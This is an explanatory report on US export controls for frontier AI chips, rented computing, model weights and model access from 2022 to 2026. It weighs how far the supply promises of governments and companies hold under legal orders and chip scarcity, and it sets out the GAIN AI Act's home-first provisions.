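# Export controls on frontier AI chips and models, and what they show about a supplier's promises under scarcity

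## What is controlled: chips, rented computing, model weights and model access

An export control requires a government licence before an item, or access to it, goes to a foreign country or person. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States applied them to the chips that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which the industry calls frontier systems. In 2025 and 2026 it also wrote controls on the systems themselves, though one of those controls was never enforced.

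These rules strongly affect the rest of the world because few countries make the goods. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI in the United States and China. They call every other country, to varying degrees, a dependent state. A bank or ministry in a dependent state buys from a firm that must obey its own government first, so each delivery depends on both the firm and that government's permission. When chips run short or the government tightens a rule, the buyer wants to know whether the firm's promise to keep supplying still holds. The answer depends heavily on what was promised, because supplying chips is very different from providing access to a model.

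### From the chip factory to the user

Suppose a bank in Warsaw uses an American AI model to look for flaws in its software. The model runs on chips in a data centre. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors that AI developers use, and factories in Taiwan make them. Other firms package and test the chips and build them into servers. The data centre's operator buys these servers by the thousand and then owns the chips outright.

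Many of the companies that depend on these chips rent access to them instead of owning them. The export rules do not define "remote access", but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives its general meaning as the use of computing power in another company's data centre while the chips, software and technology stay where they are. A developer in one country can therefore train a model on chips in another, with only data crossing the border.

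Model weights are the numbers that make some of a model's mathematical operations count for more than others. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how training produces them. Engineers first design the model's architecture, meaning the operations and their arrangement. At this stage the model's outputs are largely meaningless. The engineers then feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights. The weights hold most of the model's value, since architectures and supporting code are often public or easier to work out than new weights are to train. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable chips. Some developers let anyone download them. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and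 Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves.

With model access, the bank in Warsaw sends a request over the network to a data centre, where the developer's copy of the model processes it and sends back an answer. The bank has neither the chips nor the weights. How many customers the developer can serve at once depends on its serving capacity, which is the chips and power it has available for running the model. The data centre may be in Virginia or Frankfurt, because American developers also store weights abroad to give foreign customers good service.

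### What runs out and what a supplier can take back

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, as with bread, and non-rival if any number of people can use it without using it up, as with a recipe. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Rivalry and excludability vary independently. For example, a secret recipe is non-rival and excludable, and if a newspaper prints it, it stays non-rival but stops being excludable.

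| | Who holds it after delivery | Does use deplete it? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer | Yes. A chip in one data centre is missing from every other | No. The supplier can only refuse the next shipment, or repairs and support |
| Rented computing | The data-centre operator | Yes. Two customers cannot use the same hour of the same chip | Yes. The operator can end the service |
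| Model weights | Everyone who has a copy | No | No. Copies stay where they are and can multiply |
| Model access | The developer, which keeps the weights | The model does not wear out, but each answer takes up serving capacity | Yes, at once |

Chips are the easiest of these to keep from a buyer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Computing is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, excludable because a government can license the sale of advanced chips, and quantifiable in operations performed. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to govern on all three counts. Ansari cautions, however, that export controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after the sale, and for what, and can notice when it passes through a third country to a forbidden buyer. The controls provide no means of doing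 either.

A supplier can control who has a model's weights only while they stay secret. Once stolen, they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The supplier of an open-weight model can't withhold the weights from anyone, though users still need chips to run it.

Model access falls between the two kinds of good. A developer can copy the weights for almost nothing, but every answer takes time on a chip that could have served someone else. The developer can add a foreign customer without much effect on its customers at home only if it has idle chips.

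The last column of the table bears most directly on promises. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the state producing a frontier model can withdraw access to it in days, without notice and without regard to alliances. They were writing after Anthropic, an American developer, switched off two models for all users in June 2026 following an order from the Commerce Department. Their description fits access well and rented computing fairly well. It does not fit chips, since a country that took delivery of ten thousand last year still has them, whatever Washington decides. American law does impose some conditions on chips after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under a rule of November 2026, chips already running in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator changes whom it serves. The rule puts a duty on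 the operator but does not take the chips away.

### How American export control works

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation. It lets the Commerce Department list controlled items, forbid their unauthorised export and require licences, according to a department rule in the Federal Register (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Congress wrote in the Act that these rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and it also exempted BIS from the usual requirements to propose a rule, take comments and delay its effect. A new control can therefore take effect on the day BIS publishes it, as two of the rules in the table below did.

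The regulations contain a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips have the number 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090. What puts a chip on the list is mainly its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations that it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers that it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores

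600 × 8 = 4,800,

which is exactly the threshold for the stricter class. There is a second way in. A chip with a score of only 1,600 also falls into that class if its "performance density", the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. For a score of 1,600 that means a chip of about 270 square millimetres or less. The density test exists because a buyer could otherwise evade the threshold with a larger number of smaller chips that together do the same work.

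American export law applies to most of the world's supply of advanced chips, including those made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad comes under American jurisdiction if its makers used certain American technology, software or tools, and advanced chips generally meet that condition.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The regulations sort countries into groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions. Exporters need a licence to send them specified goods, even when the destination country alone would not require one.

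An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. The regulations state whether officials will review each kind of application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. After October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to either Saudi Arabia or China, but officials presumed approval for Saudi companies and denial for Chinese ones. BIS can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement, as it did for some chips in January 2026.

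"Export" covers more than shipment. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the same office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Many researchers at frontier developers are foreign nationals, so a control on technology can restrict what a developer shows its own staff.

For years, BIS advised companies that supplying computing capacity is not an export, because the supplier "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud industry relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export either, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Under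 this reading, the controls covered neither rented computing nor model access. The government departed from this reading for model access in June 2026 and for rented computing in November.

It is debatable whether the 2018 Act allows that. Both law firms call the step new, but they advise companies that would prefer fewer controls, so their doubts are to be expected. Better evidence is that BIS itself, according to WilmerHale, had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would have given it power over remote access. This suggests that BIS was not sure it already had that power.

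BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without a general rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter that states which exports need a licence. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, one basis for such letters, applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. Only the company receives the letter, so a foreign customer may first hear of it when deliveries stop.

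### The main steps, 2022 to 2026

BIS often releases a rule on one day, publishes it on another and puts it into effect on a third, so accounts of the same rule give dates that differ by days or weeks.

| Date | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022; published 13 October | First chip rule | Licence requirement for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 17 October 2023; published 25 October; chip rule in force 17 November | Second round of chip rules | New technical thresholds, more countries, and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms |
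| 13 January 2025; published 15 January; compliance due 15 May | Diffusion rule | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and of the most advanced closed weights |
| April and July 2025 | H20 decisions | Licence requirement for a chip made for China, then an assurance of licences |
| 13 May 2025 | Rescission of the diffusion rule announced | No enforcement; the text stayed in the regulations |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review of a stronger class of chip for China and Macau |
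| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on subsidiaries | Confirmation that the 2023 rule still covered Chinese firms' foreign units |
| 12 June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | Licence requirement for two AI models |
| 15 November 2026; published and in force 19 November | Remote-access rule | Control on rented computing; formal end of most of the diffusion rule |

The October 2022 rule was aimed mainly at the Chinese military and intelligence services. BIS held that they would use advanced chips for weapons design, faster military decisions and surveillance, and it controlled both the chips and the machines that make them. The rule came out on 7 October and took effect in stages over the following two weeks, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*.

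A year later BIS revised the 2022 rule to close gaps in it. The 2022 rule had defined a controlled chip partly by the speed of its connections to other chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) reports that the new version dropped that criterion and added the density test. After seeing Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries, BIS also extended the licence requirement to some forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The requirement also applied to deliveries anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

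Both rules were based on the view that even small numbers of chips were dangerous if certain users had them. The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in January 2025, addressed a different concern, that almost anyone with large numbers of chips could train a frontier model, which might then be stolen or diverted. BIS therefore required a licence for every destination in the world, then relaxed the requirement to varying degrees, in what Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls a three-tier framework.

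Companies based in eighteen close allies could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) names them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The existing near-ban continued for the D:5 countries and Macau. Buyers in all other countries fell in between. They could buy a modest quantity of chips after simply notifying BIS. Larger orders counted against a fixed national allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027, and a data-centre company that accepted strict security measures could apply for a special status that allowed it far more. The bank in Warsaw would have been in this middle group, because only ten of the European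 Union's 27 members were among the eighteen and Poland was not one of them.

The same rule contained the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". Open-weight models were exempt. BIS also wrote that it was placing no new restriction on using models through applications and programming interfaces, and it considered this an advantage of a policy based on the physical location of weights and chips. In early 2025, the American government therefore presented model access as something foreigners could keep using while it tightened controls on the rest of the supply.

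The diffusion rule never came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Officials were told not to enforce it, and BIS promised a replacement. But the announcement did not amend the regulations, so the rule's text stayed in them for the next eighteen months, and it was unclear which parts still applied, particularly those that repeated older rules. BIS had to confirm on 31 May 2026, for example, that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences under the 2023 rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms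 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces that uncertainty to the rollback.

Policy on sales to China moved back and forth in the meantime. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the chip, and in July that the government had assured the company it would grant licences. The government did not publish either decision as a rule, but it did publish one covering the H200, a much stronger chip. From 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of what the exporter ships, the recipient must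 screen its own customers, and the exporter must certify, among other things, that American buyers will not face a shortage. BIS expected about a hundred more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

BIS finally removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations with its November 2026 rule. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights, classification number 4E091, among the deletions. The published rules now cover chips wherever BIS thinks there is a risk, and rented computing where the customer is Chinese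 or from another embargoed country. They no longer contain a classification for the weights of frontier models, and the government's one attempt to restrict access to such models, in June 2026, relied on a letter to a single company.

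## What suppliers have promised and what backs each promise

The companies that sell American AI and the government that licenses its export have both promised to keep providing chips, computing or models. Several of these promises commit the supplier to much less than the announcements suggest, so the exact wording matters.

### The American export programme

The American government's broadest offer to its allies is Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Trump made it American policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" and told the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, data, models, security and applications. The government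 would select packages and support them with diplomacy, loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk.

All of this either instructs American officials or helps American sellers. A closing clause rules out any enforceable "right or benefit", so a foreign buyer gets nothing it could enforce in court. Presidents put this clause in almost every executive order, so it is not a sign of bad faith. Each package must also comply with American export controls, so a buyer who picks one still depends on a licence wherever the ordinary rules require it.

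The Commerce Department was more explicit in April 2026, when it invited proposals through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It wrote that selection "does not guarantee" a licence, financing or a contract. A group of companies could apply without a customer, but it had to be largely American. The department would presume that the hardware qualified if at least 51 per cent of its value came from the United States, and it generally required Americans to own and control at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. It excluded companies from "countries of concern", even as subcontractors or local partners. Buyers have conditions to meet too. According to IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, the administration's AI Action Plan called for deals that satisfy "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

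On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 groups in its programme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that there were 78 applications and that only 19 companies lead the 33 groups. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will now offer the packages abroad from a "menu", and that the packages buyers choose will get faster export-control reviews. These reviews can still end in refusal.

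That same week, the remote-access rule extended the chip licence requirement to five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. One part of the Commerce Department could therefore be offering chips to a Malaysian ministry while another part was making those chips subject to a licence.

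It is also unclear how much the programme adds to ordinary trade. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". If companies would have made the same sales without the programme, a buyer gains little security from taking part.

### Agreements with individual countries

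Bilateral agreements name a buyer and usually a quantity, so they come closer to a promise of supply. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which the two governments announced in May 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely on accounts from other research institutes, report that the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return. The framework made approval of chip sales more likely, but the Emirates still had to wait for it. The Commerce Department did not announce until November 2025 that it had authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the plan.

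An agreement with Qatar followed in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives its purpose as "to allow for the export of tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips. The agreement permits the exports, but delivery also depends on Nvidia or another company having chips to sell and choosing Qatar over its other customers.

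Other arrangements cover supply chains but not models. In late June 2026 the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and AI supply chains. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the White House was restricting their access to frontier models at the time. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). A country can join and contribute to such an arrangement without gaining any claim to use the best American models.

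Even the Emirates seem to have had no say in the June 2026 restrictions. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister responsible for advanced technology, told Axios afterwards that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions but kept the power to withdraw access again.

### Why a state promises access at all

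Research on "AI benefit sharing", or deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's benefits, helps explain these terms. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives behind calls for it. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to have more control over the technology they use. Governments of the leading AI states may also share access to advance their own interests, for instance by winning markets from a rival or rewarding partners that help enforce export controls.

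American officials have been open about the last of these. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), which announced the call for proposals, the under secretary for international trade said that the United States could stay ahead in AI only if it could export the technology to its allies.

The motive behind a promise affects how much a buyer can rely on it. A government that wants to keep customers away from Chinese suppliers has a reason to be reliable, because an interruption would send those customers to China, while one that wants influence over its customers has a reason to keep the power to interrupt supply. Summarising their research in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that some forms of sharing create dependencies that leading states can use to influence recipients, which a state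 with geopolitical aims may regard as an advantage. Both motives can be present in the same programme, and the American order refers both to strengthening relationships with allies and to securing "our continued technological dominance".

Access can also be a reward for safe conduct. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. This works only if countries expect suppliers to cut them off for breaking the rules and to keep supplying them otherwise. The conditions must therefore be public and precise enough for a buyer to know whether it meets them.

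Dennis and colleagues also raise the possibility that benefit sharing is redundant because markets will spread AI anyway. Companies do want foreign customers and already sell to most of the world, but only the US government can promise not to restrict American companies' sales abroad. Neither the 2025 order nor the 2026 call for proposals contains that promise.

### What companies have promised

Microsoft made the most direct attempt to reassure customers about a possible order from Washington to suspend service. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, promised that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. Microsoft said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It would also arrange for European partners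 to keep services running if it lost, and store backup copies of its code in Switzerland that those partners would have a legal right to use.

These are real commitments, but Microsoft did not say it would defy an order that the courts upheld. Its plan for that case depends on the partners, who would have code for running a cloud service. Having that code is different from having the weights of the AI models that customers use through the service.

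OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments, in May 2025. It offered to help build data centres in member countries and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the American government. The first project was a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. A data centre on national soil gives a country some control over its data and over who uses the chips, but much less over a closed model that runs there, since the developer still decides whether to supply and update it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about seventy per cent of projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. According to the index, countries that build data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly exchange one form of dependence on America for another.

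Ordinary customers have only the standard terms of service. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend a customer when the law prohibits it from providing the service. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use let it suspend or close an account when the law requires it. If the bank in Warsaw buys on such terms, it agrees in advance that an American order is a valid reason to cut it off. Contracts of this kind also commonly limit damages to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year, which may be far less than an interruption costs a bank.

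### Why a company cannot promise what its government may forbid

If the bank is large enough to negotiate, it might ask for a clause requiring the developer to keep serving it even if the US government forbids it. The developer can't honestly agree, because under the Export Control Reform Act a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A US court would not order the developer to commit that crime, and the bank could not force it to provide the service from Warsaw, because the developer controls the model.

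The developer can promise how it will respond to an order. It can commit to challenging the order, warning the bank as early as the law allows and helping it move to another model. It can even agree to pay damages if the law forbids it to deliver, because parties to a contract may decide who bears that risk. But few developers would want to offer this clause to many customers, because an order can cut off every foreign customer on the same day. All the claims would then arrive just as the developer lost its foreign revenue. Damages would also not give the bank the working model it needed.

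Ordinary precautions helped customers little when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski write that customers usually had no contractual remedy. Business continuity plans assume that a supplier has failed and can recover, but here the supplier was working normally and the obstacle was legal. The order applied to the developer, so customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time. A second cloud provider is therefore no protection if it offers the same model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent developers, preferably under different governments, with an open-weight model as a fallback.

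### How well each kind of backing holds

The table lists promises roughly from the weakest backing to the strongest, judged by what the buyer still has if the American government orders supply to stop.

| What stands behind the promise | Who can break it | What breaking it costs | What the buyer has after an American order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statement | Whoever made it | Reputation and later sales | Nothing |
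| A contract with damages | The company, or the government by making delivery illegal | Damages up to the agreed limit, and often none if the law forbids delivery | Perhaps money, but no service |
| A treaty or statute | The government, by withdrawing, using an exception or changing the law | A dispute with another state, or a vote in Congress | Grounds to block or delay the order |
| Weights held by a third party | The custodian, or the government by forbidding release | Penalties under the deposit agreement, if any apply | A working model, if the custodian releases it |
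| Chips in the buyer's country | No one remotely, under current rules, though the supplier can refuse replacements | Later sales | The chips, which age |
| Weights held by the buyer | No one remotely | Later sales | The model, without updates |

Even a statement in an official rule can quickly lose its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the diffusion rule that it was not restricting access to models, but the government restricted that access seventeen months later. The rule described a policy without promising to keep it, so no one would have been obliged to answer a complaint from a buyer who had treated it as a promise.

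Treaties and statutes are harder to undo because more people have to agree. None of the American promises described above went through Congress. A treaty on access would give an allied government a formal claim against the United States, though it would probably still let the United States refuse in some cases. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests. Congress can also override a treaty within American law by passing a later statute. A law requiring BIS to consult an ally before restricting its access would still leave that ally considerably better off, since the 2018 Act lets the bureau act without notice. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate for this kind of assurance, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies.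 They compare it with the arrangements governments already use for energy and defence supplies.

### Leaving the weights with a third party

Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's collapse. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral custodian, who gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy. An AI developer could deposit model weights in the same way. The custodian would check that the deposited copy runs, and the developer would replace it with each new version. If the agreed event occurred, the customer would receive the weights and run them on its own chips.

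Releasing the weights is much harder under an export order than in a bankruptcy, where no one with authority objects. The letter of June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country. Goods and software of American origin remain under American export law after they leave the United States. If a custodian in Zurich sent the weights to a ministry in Warsaw after such a letter, American officials could treat this as an unlicensed re-export. They could put the custodian on the Entity List, which would cut it off from many American goods. The custodian would so have to choose between honouring its contract with the ministry and keeping its access to American technology.

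A buyer that already has a copy of the weights when the government forbids supply is in a far better position than one that must wait for a custodian to release them. A release condition that reads "if the government forbids supply" is the least dependable kind, because it takes effect only once release may be illegal. BIS's published rules no longer list the weights of frontier models, so a developer may currently be able to send them to many allied countries without a licence.

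The developer has its own reasons to refuse, since each deposit would give thieves and foreign intelligence services another place to steal the weights from. It might accept a few well-guarded deposits with allied governments, but probably not one for every bank that asked.

### What a buyer can keep running

Buyers of open-weight models don't depend on the supplier to release the weights, since they can download them before any dispute begins. Woodward and Rogoyski advise buyers to store the weights themselves, because a government can shut down a download site or hosted service as easily as it can cut off access to a model. They wrote this after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, including their use by American companies. Buyers would still have their stored copies under such a restriction, but a company subject to American law might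 have to stop using them.

The stored weights also need hardware to run on. Moonshot recommends a system of 64 or more AI processors for its open-weight Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running open-weight or licensed models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Many governments could afford that, but they would still need to get the chips.

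## How an export control works when chips are scarce

A government that wants to run a model in its own country has to buy chips from sellers that cannot fill all their orders. In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. An export control in such a market keeps chips from one buyer and may leave more for the others, depending on which input is short and how the seller divides its supply.

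### What is short in 2026

Several firms work on each AI processor. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon. Memory companies such as SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply stacks of very fast memory, and a packaging plant joins silicon and memory on a base called a substrate. The scarcest of these inputs sets the output. If there is enough silicon for 120 processors a month, enough packaging for 110 and enough memory for 100, output is

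min(120, 110, 100) = 100,

and extra silicon would not add a single processor.

Nvidia's purchasing indicates where supply is limited. At the end of its first fiscal quarter of 2027, in April 2026, it had committed to buy $119 billion of components and manufacturing capacity. That rose to $279 billion three months later and $390 billion by 25 October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory supply agreements. It also announced new partners for substrates and packaging, and Kress said that it might pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. These commitments are better evidence of a shortage than her remark about it, because Nvidia would lose a great deal of money on them if the demand were not there. The remark would prove little by itself, since sellers like to tell investors that demand is strong.

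Electricity is a different kind of limit because it applies at the buyer's site. A rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell processors draws about 120 kilowatts, so a data centre with 12 megawatts can run at most a hundred such racks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. Sending fewer chips to Shanghai does not help a company in Virginia that is waiting for a grid connection.

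### How the seller shares out its chips

Nvidia has so far not raised its prices until the shortage disappeared, as a seller in a textbook market would. Tom's Hardware reports that the company honoured existing orders at the agreed prices while its own costs rose, and that it therefore expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent. It plans new prices for its next fiscal year. Until then, a buyer's place in the queue matters more than how much the buyer would pay.

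Nvidia does not publish a formula for that queue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready. In the quarter to October 2026 the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales, or 56 per cent. Nvidia also has a financial stake in some of its customers. It has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion in credit support for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Nvidia has a strong reason to deliver chips on time to a data centre if it would have to pay for that data centre's failure, and this reason does not apply to a ministry in Warsaw placing its first order.

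### Denying a buyer and keeping goods at home

The export controls on AI chips began as security controls, which aim to keep goods from a particular buyer whether or not the goods are scarce. A short-supply control aims to keep enough of a scarce good at home. In its pure form, it applies to friends as well as rivals, because a chip sent to Germany reduces the domestic supply as much as one sent to China. The government no longer has a reason for such a control once the shortage ends.

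The Export Control Act of 1949 let the President restrict exports for national security and foreign policy, and also to prevent an "excessive drain of scarce materials" from the domestic economy. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept short supply as a separate ground for controls. Part 754 of the export regulations still covers short supply, but it now applies to only a few goods, such as unprocessed western red cedar and horses shipped by sea. Crude oil, once its most important entry, was removed after Congress ended the general restriction on crude exports in December 2015.

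The chip rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the 1979 Act. Its statement of policy covers national security and foreign policy but does not list short supply as a separate ground for controls. An official who wants to use the 2018 Act to keep chips at home therefore has to argue that domestic supply is a matter of national security. Otherwise, Congress would have to add a rule to the Act that puts domestic buyers first, as some senators tried to do in 2025.

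### The text of the GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The opening policy statement in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) combines the two kinds of control. It says the most powerful chips, those with a processing score of 4,800 or above, should not get export licences. Less advanced chips should stay out of countries of concern "so long as United States entities are waiting" for the same chips. The binding clauses that follow mostly deal with US buyers who are waiting for chips.

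Banks and Warren, with four other senators, then put forward a longer, standalone bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Under both versions, a company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to a country of concern would have had to certify several things, and the Commerce Department would have had to refuse any application without that certification.

The first was that American buyers had a right of first refusal, meaning the seller had offered them the goods before exporting. The amendment required the seller to announce the planned sale with its price and quantity, wait at least 15 business days, and give preference to any American who asked to buy on those terms. The standalone bill kept the 15 days but protected commercial secrets, so the seller would not have to publish prices or customers' names. It also required the American buyer to take "material steps" to complete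 the purchase within another 15 business days, so that a company could not block an export merely by expressing interest.

The seller also had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests. The amendment did not define "backlog". In the standalone bill, a request counted toward a backlog if a purchase order, contract or other normal commercial document stated the quantity, price and delivery time, and the seller had not met it or would not be able to meet it within standard lead times. A wait of several months would not have been a backlog if that was normal for the industry. The seller also could not export if it could reasonably foresee that the sale would, within the next 12 months, create a backlog or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers.

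Another clause would have barred the seller from giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gave Americans. This would have stopped a chip company from selling off its stock abroad at a discount while Americans paid full price, but foreign buyers could still have paid more than Americans did.

The sponsors wanted to help small businesses, start-ups and universities, but the certificate protected "United States persons" in general, and the standalone bill expressly gave officials no power to choose among them. If a university and a large cloud company both wanted the same chips, the seller would have decided which to supply first. The protection also depended on the buyer's nationality, regardless of where the chips were going. An American cloud company ordering chips for a data centre in Frankfurt would have been protected, and the bank in Warsaw might have benefited by renting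 computing from it.

### Which countries the Act covered

The home-first certificate applied only to countries under an American arms embargo and to "countries of concern". The amendment also required an export licence for most of the world, but it exempted three groups of countries that include Poland and most other American allies. Early reports gave the Act a much wider reach. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described it as putting American buyers ahead of clients in other countries, including allies. Some readers probably confused the two requirements.

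The amendment defined a country of concern as any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed state. A government on good terms with Washington could have come under the rule because of an intelligence assessment it never saw. The standalone bill replaced this definition with a list based on existing country groups, plus Macau and Hong Kong. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* puts the total at about two dozen countries. The bill also covered companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, wherever they took delivery.

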